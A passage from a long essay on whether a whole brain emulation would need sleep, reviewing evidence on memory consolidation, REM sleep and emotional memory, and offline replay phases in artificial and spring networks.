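The evidence that sleep protects memories is the oldest and probably the most secure. In 1914 Rosa Heine reported that people who learned syllables just before going to bed remembered them better 24 hours later than people who learned them earlier in the day. Both groups slept before the test, but the bedtime learners took in less new material straight after learning. Nobody seriously disputes that new learning can disrupt recent memories, or that a sleeper learns very little. But protection can't explain why cutting ripples short harms memory in a rat that goes on resting, or why a smell that was present during learning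 helps memory when a person smells it again while asleep.

Those experiments give strong evidence in rodents, and reasonably good evidence in people, that the sleeping brain actively processes memories. The evidence is weaker for reorganization, the idea that the hippocampus gradually transfers a memory to the cortex in a more general form. In one study, people napped after learning the locations of faces. Over the next three months, recalling the locations came to involve the hippocampus less and the prefrontal cortex more. The experiments on rats that lost their hippocampus at different times also suggest that memories move. But most ripple and odour experiments test whether an animal or person remembers, not where the memory is stored. Lutz and colleagues accept that researchers still disagree about what kind of information reaches the cortex and how synapses there store it.

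The claim that only sleep can consolidate memories has the weakest support. Awake ripples contribute to learning, quiet rest helps people remember, and Driessen's mice kept a memory through an hour without sleep when the researchers imposed OFF periods on their cortex. Sleep may still be the best opportunity for consolidation in an ordinary brain, because the senses are quiet and the hippocampus can send information outwards. The decisive test would be to keep an animal awake for weeks while supplying all the replay it would have had in sleep, which nobody has done yet.

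### An emulation that goes on learning

An emulation would still need consolidation if it kept the hippocampus and cortex as they are and continued to learn. This is true even at level 4, because the problem comes from how fast the synapses change and how much the cortex's representations overlap. Extra computer memory would not solve it. In the penguin example, the unit lost what it had learned about robins because the two birds shared a weight, not because it lacked storage.

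Acetylcholine helps determine whether information flows into the hippocampus or out of it, but a level 4 emulation leaves it out, since neurotransmitter concentrations first appear at level 6. The builders would also have to write a rule that weakens the hippocampus's output during waking and restores it during NREM sleep. If they fixed the output at its waking level, the emulation might sleep and produce ripples every night while its cortex learned little. They would also have to include the thalamus, since spindles begin there, and get the timing of the rhythms right.

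An emulated person without consolidation would keep new memories for longer than H.M. did, because the hippocampus would still work. The person could remember this morning's conversation and perhaps last week's. McClelland and colleagues note that strengthened synapses in the hippocampus can hold their strength for days to weeks. After that, most new memories of facts and events would fade before the cortex had learned them. The person might get to know a new neighbour over a few days and not recognise them after a month apart.

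Childhood memories and general knowledge would probably last much longer, since they are already in the cortex. But the cortex changes slightly with every waking experience, so without replay to mix in other material, years of repetitive work could slowly damage this older knowledge. Training on penguins damaged what the network had learned about other animals in the same way. The operators could restore the cortex from an old backup, but that would also erase everything learned since.

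It is less certain that the emulation would have to sleep to avoid this. Its operators could trigger replay during pauses in the person's activity by temporarily raising the hippocampus's output to its level in sleep. But this might stop the hippocampus from recording what was happening at the time, since storing an experience and training the cortex seem to need information to flow in opposite directions between the two regions. The person might then have a gap in memory for each pause, even if they had been awake throughout.

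## Processing emotional experience

An emulation could consolidate all its memories and still have trouble with the feelings attached to them. People often feel better about a frightening or humiliating day after sleeping, although they still remember what happened. Some researchers attribute this change to REM sleep. Others have found that sleep leaves the feelings mostly unchanged, or even preserves feelings that would otherwise have faded.

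### Sleeping to forget and to remember

In 2009, Matthew Walker and Els van der Helm, sleep researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that REM sleep consolidates the content of an emotional memory and weakens its emotional charge. For someone who met a snake in a forest, the content includes what the snake looked like and where it was, while the charge includes the fear and the racing heart. *The Interaction of REM Fragmentation and Night-Time Arousal* sets out this hypothesis, under which the person can eventually remember the snake without feeling afraid again.

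The hypothesis relies on the unusual chemistry of REM sleep. Noradrenaline is high during a stressful experience, but in REM sleep the locus coeruleus stops firing, so noradrenaline can fall lower than in waking or deep NREM sleep. The hippocampus is active during REM sleep, as is the amygdala, which helps produce fear. The brain can therefore reactivate a distressing memory without the surge of noradrenaline that came with the original event.

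Cabrera, Koymans and colleagues (2024), in *Overnight neuronal plasticity and adaptation to emotional distress*, describe how this might weaken the emotional charge. High noradrenaline causes enzymes to add a phosphate group to GluA1, the AMPA receptor component that Driessen and colleagues measured. This keeps the receptors in the synapse, so the synapse strengthens easily and resists weakening. When noradrenaline is very low, signals that arrive at the peak of the local theta rhythm still strengthen the synapse, but those that arrive at the trough weaken it. After animals explored a new track, their hippocampal neurons fired at theta peaks in REM sleep for the first two days and at troughs from about the fifth day. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that REM sleep keeps strengthening a memory while it is new, and weakens its links to the amygdala once it is familiar.

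Noradrenaline drains away slowly after the locus coeruleus falls silent, but it shoots back up when the sleeper stirs. The length of each unbroken stretch of REM sleep should therefore matter as well as the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *t* minutes into REM sleep noradrenaline has fallen to this fraction of its starting level:

*n*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/2)

If synapses weaken only when *n* is below 0.2, weakening starts 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2, minutes into each period of REM sleep. Fifteen unbroken minutes of REM sleep would then give nearly 12 minutes of weakening, while five separate three-minute periods would give none because each would end before weakening starts.

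### The amygdala with and without sleep

In *The human emotional brain without sleep* (2007), Seung-Schik Yoo, Walker and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 healthy students, 14 of whom had been awake for 35 hours, according to Scientific American. The students looked at pictures ranging from wicker baskets to tarantulas and burn victims. When the pictures were gruesome, the amygdala was 60% more active in the sleep-deprived students than in the others. *Experimentally induced REM sleep fragmentation affects psychophysiological habituation to emotional stimuli* adds that sleep loss weakens the amygdala's connection with the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps restrain it, and strengthens its connection with the locus coeruleus.

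The difference was large, but the students had lost all their sleep, not just REM sleep, and they were seeing the pictures for the first time. The experiment shows that a sleep-deprived brain overreacts to new things, but not that sleep reduces the emotion attached to an old memory.

In 2011, Van der Helm, Walker and colleagues tested whether sleep weakens emotional reactions to pictures people have already seen. Thirty-four adults rated 150 pictures twice, 12 hours apart, and one group slept in between while the other stayed awake (Bownds, 2011, *REM sleep chills out amygdala, reduces emotional reactivity*). After sleep, the amygdala responded less to the pictures and people felt less strongly about them. The original paper, *REM sleep depotentiates amygdala activity to previous emotional experiences*, links this change to the physiology of REM sleep. The amygdala's response fell most in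 people with the weakest gamma waves (30 to 40 cycles a second) over the front of the brain during REM sleep. The researchers took weak gamma as a sign of low noradrenaline, but the evidence for that link comes from rodents.

Wassing, Lakbila-Kamal and colleagues (2019), in *Restless REM sleep impedes overnight amygdala adaptation*, tried to influence this process with an odour. Their volunteers, who ranged from good sleepers to people with insomnia, smelled it during a distressing experience in the evening and again during REM sleep. The odour increased the overnight fall in the amygdala's response in volunteers with sound REM sleep and reduced it in those with restless REM sleep. This fits the idea that a memory needs an uninterrupted period of low noradrenaline to lose its emotional intensity, but the researchers did not assign volunteers to sleep well or badly, so restless sleepers may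 differ in other ways.

### Studies that found no reduction

The wider evidence is much less favourable. Lipinska, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Preferential consolidation of emotional reactivity during sleep*, reviewed 24 studies that compared people's reactions to emotional material before and after sleep or a similar time awake, and pooled the results of 14. In the five with bodily measures, such as heart rate and sweating, the average effect of sleep on reactions to negative material was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.44 to 0.49). In the 12 with ratings of how unpleasant the material was, it was −0.07 (−0.52 to 0.39). Both averages are close to zero, but the intervals include moderate effects in either direction, and the ratings of unpleasantness varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

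The only significant effect on negative material went against the hypothesis. In six studies that asked people how aroused they felt, negative material became about 0.3 standard deviations more arousing after sleep than after time awake.

Cabrera and colleagues read the literature more favourably. They count seven studies of self-reported distress that found a benefit of sleep and ten that found no change or no difference between sleep and waking, yet they describe a slight majority as supporting a benefit. Eight of the ten mixed new negative pictures into the second session, but only one of the seven did. Cabrera and colleagues think the new pictures upset people afresh and hid the improvement. They may be right, but they noticed the pattern after the results were known. Without new pictures, an experimenter also can't tell whether a particular memory has become less upsetting or the person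 has become calmer overall.

Experiments that deprive people of REM sleep are a more direct test. Cabrera and colleagues cite three in which distress persisted or worsened, one in which it fell, and another in which it fell whether people missed REM or NREM sleep.

Colombo, Baldassarri and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Processing in a Nap Paradigm*, recorded feelings and bodily responses in 80 people, half of whom took an afternoon nap. Twenty of the nappers reached REM sleep and 20 did not. Everyone saw the same 28 pictures before and after, half of them neutral and half showing things like injuries. The nappers who reached REM sleep reported a larger fall in arousal at the negative pictures than the other nappers did, as Walker and van der Helm would predict. But the heart's brief slowing at unpleasant sights increased in the REM group and decreased in the other nappers.

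REM sleep may not explain either difference, because the nappers who reached it also slept longer, for an average of 83 minutes compared with 45 for the others, and had much more deep NREM sleep. They did not remember the negative pictures any better.

A rival hypothesis holds that REM sleep preserves or even increases a memory's emotional charge. Lipinska and colleagues describe a study of 12 men who reacted more strongly to negative pictures after sleep rich in REM. Preliminary results in *Targeted memory reactivation during REM sleep* suggest that prompting memories during REM sleep may increase the brain's electrical response to negative pictures seen earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the odour experiment.

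Timing might reconcile the two hypotheses. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* proposes that REM sleep heightens the emotional part of a memory at first and reduces it later. *Impaired emotional memory dissipation in insomnia disorder* followed people for a week and found that more REM sleep predicted a larger fall in arousal in response to negative memories in healthy sleepers, but not in people with insomnia. The timing proposal is plausible and resembles the shift from theta peaks to troughs in animals, but it fits almost any result from a single night unless it specifies when the change should occur.

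The evidence is also weak for the other half of the original hypothesis, that sleep favours the content of emotional memories. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* describes two meta-analyses in which sleep helped emotional memories no more than neutral ones. One did find an advantage for emotional memories after REM-rich sleep, but that finding came from only a few studies. Cunningham, Stickgold and Kensinger (2022), in *Investigating the effects of sleep and sleep loss*, warn that sleep may contribute only a little to emotional memory, and that journals' preference for positive results may have made the effect look larger. The animal experiments suggest a believable way sleep could reduce emotional charge, but the human evidence doesn't establish that a normal night's sleep reliably does this.

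### Memories and neuromodulators

Part of the confusion comes from treating two functions as one. One of them, changing the emotion that a particular memory evokes, is computational. It involves changing synapses, especially those that link the memory to the amygdala. Any system that can learn a strong fear from one bad experience needs some way to revise that fear later.

Restoring the balance of neuromodulators is a chemical task, but their levels affect computation. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine, that adjust how large populations of neurons respond and learn. Cabrera and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated the locus coeruleus of animals in a familiar place, and the hippocampus encoded the place as if it were new. When the researchers blocked the locus coeruleus in a new place, the hippocampus used its map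 of a familiar one.

A person can have a problem with one function and not the other. Someone who is generally calm may still be terrified by one memory, while someone who has missed a night's sleep may overreact to everything. Van der Helm's experiment, in which people saw the same pictures twice, is mainly evidence about memories, and Yoo's is mainly about general reactivity.

It is unclear how much sleep helps restore the balance. Lipinska and colleagues report that people feel more depressed, anxious and angry after losing sleep, and that the effect grows the longer they stay awake. Yet Cabrera and colleagues point out that if sleep lowered emotional reactivity in general, people seeing pictures for the first time should react less in the morning than in the evening. None of the studies they reviewed reported this. An ordinary day may disturb the balance too little to notice, unlike a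 missed night. Alternatively, the bad mood after a missed night could come mostly from adenosine or overworked synapses rather than noradrenaline.

### An emulation's emotional life

A level 6 emulation, which includes neurotransmitters, would inherit both problems. Bad experiences would leave strong links to its amygdala, and its locus coeruleus would need quiet periods for noradrenaline to fall. A level 4 emulation has no noradrenaline, so its builders would have to set its effects by hand, perhaps with a number that controls how easily synapses strengthen. That number would not drift after a long day unless someone programmed it to, so the chemical problem might disappear. The emotional memories would remain, because synapses store them.

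Setting the number once and leaving it alone could make distressing memories worse. If the number stayed at its waking level, simulated REM sleep would reactivate these memories in conditions that favour strengthening them. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in restless REM sleep, and that having no REM sleep at all may be better. They offer this as a possible reason why REM deprivation can relieve depression. If the number stayed at its REM level, the emulated person might not register new events as new or important. The builders would need to raise and lower it at the right times, as with acetylcholine.

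The emulation might not need sleep to revise its emotional memories, because waking brains can do some of this. Lipinska and colleagues note that people react less and less to upsetting pictures when they see them repeatedly in a safe place. Cabrera and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers controlled the theta rhythms of the hippocampus and amygdala in mice that were learning that a warning signal had become harmless. The mice lost their fear quickly when the two rhythms were out of step. Keeping the rhythms in step slowed this learning and left the mice more afraid the next day.

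An emulation's operators could adjust the same timing without lasers or electrodes, or weaken the links to the amygdala directly. They would have to choose the links carefully, because some fear of snakes is useful and a person who lost all such fears would not be much like the original.

The effect of removing REM sleep from an emulation depends on which account of human sleep is right. If Walker and van der Helm are right, the emulated person would gradually accumulate distress. If REM sleep preserves emotional charge, the person might instead become emotionally flat. If the averages in the meta-analysis reflect a true lack of effect, the person's feelings about the past would hardly change. Dreams might also matter. *Evidence of an active role of dreaming in emotional memory processing* found that emotional reactions faded overnight only in people who recalled a dream, but the researchers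 did not record the sleep stage in which the dreams occurred.

A mistake here would change an emulated person's mood without impairing their work. Failed memory consolidation would be easy to notice, because the person would forget a neighbour. Someone whose memories kept their full emotional intensity would recognise the neighbour and work as well as before, but might still be furious about an argument from years ago. Cabrera and colleagues describe people with insomnia whose brains and bodies responded to distressing memories from decades earlier much as other people's respond to new distress. Poor sleep may have caused this, or lasting distress may have disrupted their sleep.

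Tests of memory and skill would miss such a change. Asking the person might not be enough either, because the feelings Colombo's nappers reported did not match their heart responses. The operators could record the simulated amygdala each time the person recalled the same event and see whether its response grew over the months. To tell a fault from ordinary bitterness, they would also need to know how the original person's feelings about such events changed over time.

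## Whether learning systems without biology need an offline phase

Every animal that sleeps is both living tissue and a learning system, so it is hard to separate the biological reasons for sleep from the computational ones in animal experiments. Artificial networks learn without any tissue, so if they also benefit from an offline phase, in which a system takes no new input and reorganizes what it has stored, waste, infection or leaking electrons can't explain the benefit. Some networks work much better with such a phase, while others work as well without one.

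### Early theories

In 1983, Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed that REM sleep is a form of reverse learning, in which random signals from the brainstem set off unwanted patterns of activity in the cortex and the brain weakens the connections that support them. That year, John Hopfield and two colleagues tried a similar procedure, "unlearning", in a simulated network that stored memories as stable patterns. They started the network in random states, let it settle, and slightly weakened the connections behind whatever pattern it settled into. This suppressed false memories and made the real ones easier to recall.

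The wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 1995, trains a neural network in a "wake" phase and a "sleep" phase. The network has one set of connections for interpreting data and another for generating it. In the wake phase, it interprets real data and adjusts the generating connections to reproduce that data. In the sleep phase, it generates imaginary data and adjusts the interpreting connections to recover what produced it.

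*The Overfitted Brain* (Hoel, 2020) proposes that dreams help the brain to generalize by presenting it with corrupted versions of the world. A network overfits when it learns the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Engineers often prevent this by adding noise to the examples. Hoel argues that a day's experience is a similarly narrow sample, and that dreams play the role of the noise. If so, someone who stopped dreaming should still be able to memorize things but should have more trouble applying them to new situations.

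In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) studied an agent built from the language model Claude Opus 5.5. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the agent learned by keeping notes, which it revised each night from a transcript of that day's conversations. Over ten simulated days, Zou corrupted 5 to 40% of the messages in the transcripts, either by altering details or by inserting text from *Moby-Dick*. Altering details in 40% of the messages reduced the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 76% to 60%. The inserted text had no consistent effect on recall. Neither kind of corruption helped the agent apply what it had learned to new tasks.

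This result is only weak evidence against Hoel's hypothesis, as Zou recognizes. The hypothesis concerns a learner that knows little beyond its own experience, but the model had been trained on so much text before the experiment that it could recognize a passage of *Moby-Dick* and leave it out of its notes. Zou speculates that learners with less prior knowledge gain more from distorted replay. If so, dreams might matter less for an emulation of an adult than for one of a child.

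### Sleep-like replay in artificial networks

Most recent work on sleep in machines is about catastrophic forgetting. *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks* (Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that learned to recognize handwritten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9. Without any remedy for forgetting, the network finished with 19% accuracy on all ten digits, about what it would score by recognizing only the last two.

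Tadros and colleagues then added a sleep-like phase after each pair. They made the artificial neurons either fire or stay silent, as real neurons do, and fed the network random dots instead of digits. A dot was more likely to appear where past images had been bright on average, but the network never saw an old image again. A connection grew stronger when the two neurons it joined fired in sequence, and weaker when the receiving neuron fired while the sending one was silent.

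With these phases, accuracy rose to 48% on the digits and from 19% to 45% on a harder set of colour photographs. Random input was enough to recover part of the old knowledge, so it must have survived in the connections in some form. The team could see how the recovery happened in a smaller network. Training on new images had made the neurons for those images respond to old ones as well, and the sleep phase mostly weakened this unwanted response.

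Accuracy after sleep remained far below the 98% reached by a network trained on all the digits at once. Other methods also did better than sleep on the digits. Restricting new learning to changes that interfere little with old tasks gave 77% without a sleep phase, though it did worse than sleep on the photographs. Keeping 0.75% of the old images and mixing them into later training gave 80%, or 86% with the sleep phase added. Sleep-like replay therefore helps, but the experiment does not show that a network needs it.

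Catastrophic forgetting also occurs in networks that communicate by spikes, as the neurons in a level 4 emulation would. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, training on a second task reduced performance on the first to chance, and alternating the new training with sleep prevented this. An earlier study, *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, lists three engineering alternatives: retraining on all the old material, using a second network to recreate it, and freezing the synapses that old memories depend on. Retraining requires the original data, and the other two methods can limit the network's design or what it can learn.

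An offline phase can protect old memories without replaying them. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) describes a network that goes offline once after each task and processes that task's training data again. It uses what it extracts to limit later changes to its connections, and it never revisits earlier tasks.

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) argue that any system that keeps learning should alternate between active and sleep phases. They compare ordinary language models to people who can't form new lasting memories, because a model forgets a conversation once it ends unless engineers retrain it. In their system's sleep phase, knowledge moves from parts that change quickly to parts that change slowly, and the model then trains on examples it generated itself. The method improved learning in their tests. However,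 part of the method is activating unused connections to hold the transferred knowledge, and an emulated brain wouldn't have these spare connections unless its builders added them.

### A spring network that loses its ability to learn

These networks went offline because their designers made them, usually with the brain in mind. Elmeligy, Pashine and Schwarz (2026), in *Why do continual physical learners need sleep?*, asked whether learning itself could create a reason to stop, even in a system without neurons. They simulated networks of 128 points joined by about 360 springs. In each task, they applied a force across one spring, and the network had to produce a chosen tension in another. The network learned as each spring changed its stiffness according to the forces acting on it.

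After three practice tasks, 50 such networks worked through nine new tasks mixed with repeats of old ones. The later a new task came, the fewer networks learned it. The same tasks were easier for networks that started them right after the practice tasks, so the difficulty came mainly from what the networks had already learned.

Elmeligy and colleagues explain the decline with a quantity they call dominance. If someone pulls on the two ends of a spring, the spring carries part of the load and the surrounding network carries the rest. A spring's dominance, *f*, is the share it carries itself:

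*f* = *k*/(*k* + *k*ₑ)

Here *k* is the spring's stiffness and *k*ₑ is the stiffness of the surrounding network between the same two points. A spring with a dominance near 1 carries almost everything, and one near 0 carries almost nothing. In both cases, making the spring slightly stiffer or softer hardly changes how the network responds, so the spring is of little use for learning. Springs in between are more useful. The team defined the network's learning capacity, *C*, and its polarization, *P*, as sums over all the springs:

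*C* = Σ *f*(1 − *f*)

*P* = Σ (*f* − average *f*)²

Because of the geometry of the network, the dominances always add up to the same total. If one spring gains, others must lose. Writing *N* for the number of springs, the two sums expand to *C* = Σ*f* − Σ*f*² and *P* = Σ*f*² − *N*(average *f*)². When they are added, Σ*f*² cancels and only fixed quantities remain, so

*C* + *P* = *B*

where *B* is constant. Four springs are enough to show the trade-off:

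| Dominance of each spring | *C* | *P* | *C* + *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

The evidence that learning uses up capacity comes from the simulations, not the equation, which holds for any set of numbers with a fixed total. As the networks learned, some springs came to carry nearly all their load and others very little, and networks with less capacity left were less likely to learn the next task. Elmeligy and colleagues compare this to the saturated synapses of the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis and treat *P* as a form of sleep pressure.

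### Why repair during learning goes wrong

To restore capacity, the network has to soften the springs with above-average dominance and stiffen the rest. But a spring's dominance depends on the whole network, and each spring can respond only to its own stretching. Elmeligy and colleagues solved this by shaking the network with small random forces. The average energy in a spring, divided by the strength of the shaking, then equals the spring's dominance.

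This measurement works only while the network is idle. During a task, the task stretches the springs too, and the reading becomes

reading = *f* + *κ*

where *κ* is the extra energy from the task and can never be negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average dominance is 0.7 and a spring's own dominance is 0.6. The spring should become stiffer. If the task adds 0.3, the reading is 0.9, and the repair rule softens the spring instead. The springs that the task stretches most are the ones this error affects most, so repair during learning tends to weaken the connections in use.

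The team compared repair after each task with repair during it, using the same number of readings. They scored the networks on the current task and the two before it. Networks that repaired themselves offline did much better than those that did it while learning. In all 50 networks, repair during learning was worse than no repair. Adding the random forces without repair made little difference, so they did not cause the poor results.

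The error always runs in one direction, which allows a compromise. A spring whose reading is below average must truly have low dominance, so it can safely be stiffened during a task. A high reading may come from the task, so softening has to wait. Networks that stiffened springs while learning and softened them offline did about as well as networks that did all their repair offline. The reverse arrangement did much worse in all 50 networks. Similarly, quiet neurons in the visual cortex of rats recover during waking, as Hengen and Turrigiano found, while overactive ones recover during sleep. Elmeligy and colleagues suggest that a contaminated signal might explain this timing too, but nobody has tested the idea.

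Networks that missed three or six rounds of repair needed extra repair afterwards, but less than they had missed, much as people make up only part of their lost sleep. Repair helped most when about 40% of the tasks were new. It did harm when all of them were familiar, because random shaking carries no information about past tasks, so repair erodes some of what the network knows. Too much repair therefore made the network forget, though with too little it became unable to learn. Even so, repair guided by the readings worked better in 49 of the 50 networks than moving every spring back towards its original stiffness.

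This is the clearest demonstration so far that a learning system with no biology can have a reason to stop and repair itself. It has limits as a model of the brain. The team, rather than the networks, set the sleep schedule and decided how much repair was enough. The fixed total holds for springs, electrical resistors and pipes that respond in proportion to the force on them, but neurons don't respond that way, and no one has found a corresponding total for synapses.

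The network needs to go offline partly because each spring has to rely on its own readings. A computer simulating the network can calculate every dominance directly from the stiffnesses, whatever task is under way. Elmeligy and colleagues accept that repair could continue during learning if the network could separate the strain of the task from the shaking. They add that a large network could repair idle regions while others worked, which is close to what Driessen and colleagues did with patches of mouse cortex.

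*Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) gives another reason to postpone changes. Its network consists of coupled oscillators that store information in the relative timing of their rhythms. Changing the connections while the network runs can synchronize all the oscillators and destroy that information. When the network only marked connections during waking and changed them offline, it could learn about 67% more before becoming unstable. Brains have rhythms too, so this network may be a closer analogy to them than springs are, but it was small and Trappe designed it around separate waking and offline phases.

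### Replay without an offline phase

A third group, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), tried to remove the offline phase. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, they built a network that replays old examples while it works on new ones. The network depends on sparse activity, meaning that only the 10% of units with the strongest input in each hidden layer respond to an image, and the rest stay silent.

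The network learns from 16 new images at a time. After each batch, it also trains on 16 images from a store of up to 1,000 old ones. A masking rule allows this replay to change a connection only if at least one of the two units it joins is silent for all the new images.

Changes to the permitted connections hardly affect how the network handles the new images. If the sending unit is silent, its activity is 0, so the connection carries no signal whether its strength is 0.3 or 0.8. If the receiving unit is silent, the change may alter its total input, but the unit stays silent unless that total exceeds the total input of one of the active units. Zhang and colleagues prevent this for many units by keeping every unit that has just been active silent during the next batch. This rotation also leaves more connections free for replay. In practice, a replay update changed the network's answer for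 about 0.3% of the new images, mostly because the final layer had no mask.

They tested the network on split-MNIST, which presents handwritten digits in pairs and which Tadros and colleagues also used. It reached 91.6% with no offline phase. The table compares it with a version that replays old images only in an offline "night" and with two established methods that also have no offline phase. ER-ACE mixes old examples into training and stops new classes from disrupting old ones. DER++ also stores the network's earlier responses to the old examples and trains it to reproduce them.

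| Method | Accuracy after five passes through the data | Accuracy after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Masked replay with rotation | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| Offline night, same network | 89.0% | 76.9% |
| ER-ACE | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| DER++ | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| DER++ with the same small batches | 93.1% | 90.2% |

The masked network's lead over the offline network after five passes is fragile, because it shrank to 0.3 points on a second set of test images. Its lead after one pass is much larger, but the offline network had little practice with only one night per task. The difference during learning is more important. The masked network identified 97.7% of new images correctly before training on them, compared with 87.6% for the offline network.

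Rival methods did better than masked replay in several settings. DER++ was 1.5 points ahead after five passes when it used the same small batches. With a store of 5,000 old images, it reached 95.7%, against 93.8% for masked replay. On a harder set of photographs, ER-ACE scored 31.6% and DER++ 30.7%, while masked replay scored 28.4%. But neither rival has an offline phase, so their success supports the broader conclusion that artificial networks can avoid catastrophic forgetting without one.

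The mask contributed little to accuracy. It mainly kept replay from disturbing the work in progress. Rotation with unmasked replay reached 91.5%, while masking without rotation reached 88.0%. Silencing the recently active units worked better than halving their activity. Zhang and colleagues see a parallel with the OFF periods in Driessen's mice.

Zhang and colleagues' program, which ran without an offline phase, made 35 times as many replay updates as the offline version and took about six times as long to train, though the researchers had not tried to make it efficient.

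Zhang's network and the spring network are compatible because they face different problems. A force anywhere in a spring network spreads through the whole of it, so no part is silent, and the problem is a shrinking capacity to learn. Zhang's network has many silent units, and the problem is keeping old knowledge from being overwritten. Zhang's method also relies on a computer being able to pass the new images through the network, record which units responded, and then pass the old images through the same units. The cortex is sparsely active, like Zhang's network, but it can't do this because a neuron has only one voltage at a time, so it can't respond to the present and take part in a separate replay at once.

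A pause for replay can still be very short. In Xie (2026), *Learning to Forget*, a small language model interrupts its work for brief "sleep micro-cycles", which turn down its attention to outdated entries in its short-term memory. After a piece of information had changed five times, the model gave the latest version 99.5% of the time, while models without the cycles scored below 18%. The cycles change what the model attends to, not its connections, so they reduce the influence of outdated information in working memory but don't consolidate anything.

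### Forgetting in order to generalize

Even if replay can happen at any time, the brain might need to process a memory after the event instead of during it. *Why the Brain Consolidates* (Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that consolidation is a form of forgetting. It removes the details of an experience that don't help to predict anything, which makes the memory easier to apply to new situations.

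They express this in terms of information. Let *X* be an experience, *Z* the memory of it, and *Y* the outcome worth predicting. The surplus, *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*), is the information the memory holds about the experience beyond what the outcome already reveals. The generalization gap is how much worse a system does on new cases than on those it learned from. In outline, it has an upper limit that depends on the surplus:

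gap ≲ √[(*I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) + *c*)/*n*]

Here *n* is the number of examples and *c* reflects the complexity of the system that forms the memories. Reducing the surplus lowers the limit but does not guarantee a smaller gap.

Fountas and colleagues conclude that the brain should record in detail first and compress later. Suppose, as an invented example, that an experience contains 10 bits of information, of which 3 help to predict what happens next. A memory that records everything has 7 surplus bits, and removing them makes the memory incomplete, so no single memory can be both complete and free of surplus. An animal in a new situation can't yet tell which 3 bits will matter, so compression might have to wait.

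Their simulations suggest that compressing memories later helps, at least in large networks. In one, a network replayed its stored memories as simplified "dreams" and trained on those instead of the originals. This did little for networks that represented each image with fewer than 64 numbers, because they had no room for surplus detail. With 256 numbers or more, the replaying network had a smaller generalization gap and did better on new images. In another simulation, forcing the network to compress harder as it first took in the images also narrowed the gap, but it reduced accuracy, whereas later refinement did not.

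However, revising memories later need not require an offline phase. The conflict arises when the same memory must keep its details and be compressed at the same time. A brain could avoid this by keeping the details in the hippocampus while the cortex built a compressed version, and Fountas and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus keeps details the cortex discards. They also expect the brain to compress a memory further whenever it recalls it, which happens during waking. In their experiment with a language model, stored entries were rewritten both during pauses and when the model retrieved them. The argument gives a good reason to revise memories after the event, but a weaker reason to cut off the senses while doing so.

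### Branwen's case against sleep for machines

Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that animals sleep and play because of constraints on their bodies and brains, so a machine without those constraints may never need to do either. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but a robot cat could start with the skills of every robot cat before it.

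Branwen applies the same reasoning to three proposed functions of dreaming and argues that none would require robots to shut down for eight hours a day. If dreams make the brain's model of the world more reliable, a server farm could do that work while the robot stayed awake. If they rehearse movements, engineers could train the model once before release and let each robot adapt to its own body in seconds. If sleep keeps synapses from growing too strong, a simple rule could continuously limit the strength of every connection.

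This claim is persuasive for machines that engineers design from scratch, and the results for masked replay and DER++ support it. Some of Branwen's own support is weaker. Branwen cites GPT-4, which did well with no provision for sleep, but its connections stopped changing after training. It avoided catastrophic forgetting in use because it learned nothing lasting, which is the limitation Behrouz and colleagues want to fix. Moving the work of dreaming to a server farm also keeps the offline processing and changes only which machine does it.

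The argument applies less well to an emulation. Engineers can choose a robot's learning rules to suit its hardware and replace any that cause trouble. An emulation's learning rules come from the scanned brain, along with decades of memories that those rules formed. A new rule might read or change the old synapses in ways the original rule never would. Even if the new rule worked, the emulation would gradually become a less faithful copy.

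Each of Branwen's three remedies runs into this difficulty. Training before release gives an emulation everything its original knew on the day of the scan, but whatever the emulation learns afterwards still has to reach the cortex. A limit on synaptic strength prevents runaway growth but does not determine which memories are protected. The operators of a server farm could run a second copy of the emulation that sleeps while the first stays awake, but they would then have to merge the two. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 5 when they make the copy. The waking version learns something that raises it to 8, while the sleeping version lowers it to 3. Adding both changes gives 6, but the sleeping version made its reduction without the new lesson, so the result may preserve neither the lesson nor the older memories.

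Masked replay would avoid such clashes by keeping the two sets of changes on different synapses, but it would be hard to apply to the brain. Zhang's network learns from labeled images and keeps exact copies of old ones, while a person's experience has few labels and the hippocampus stores only a compressed version of it.

The reply to Branwen shows that an emulation would inherit the brain's problems, but not that it must solve them by sleeping at night. Unlike a brain, a computer could stop the emulated person between one moment and the next, save the voltage of every neuron, run a few seconds of replay, and restore the voltages while keeping the changes to the synapses. If the computer ran faster than real time, it could make up the delay before anyone in the outside world noticed. The person would seem to stay awake all day even though their emulated brain had gone offline hundreds of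 times.

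## What an emulation could drop, by level of detail

Which functions of sleep an emulation could drop depends on what its builders chose to model. For example, operators would only stop an emulated person hundreds of times a day to run replay if that person had memories to consolidate, and not every emulation would have them. The main writings on emulation contain a good deal about bodies and brain chemistry but very little about sleep.

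### What writers on emulation say about sleep

Sandberg and Bostrom mention sleep only once, as an example of the activity a working emulation should produce, and never ask whether an emulation would need to sleep. The question is still relevant to their criteria for success, which require a full emulation of a human brain to have a person's whole capacity to learn and to change over the long term as a person does.

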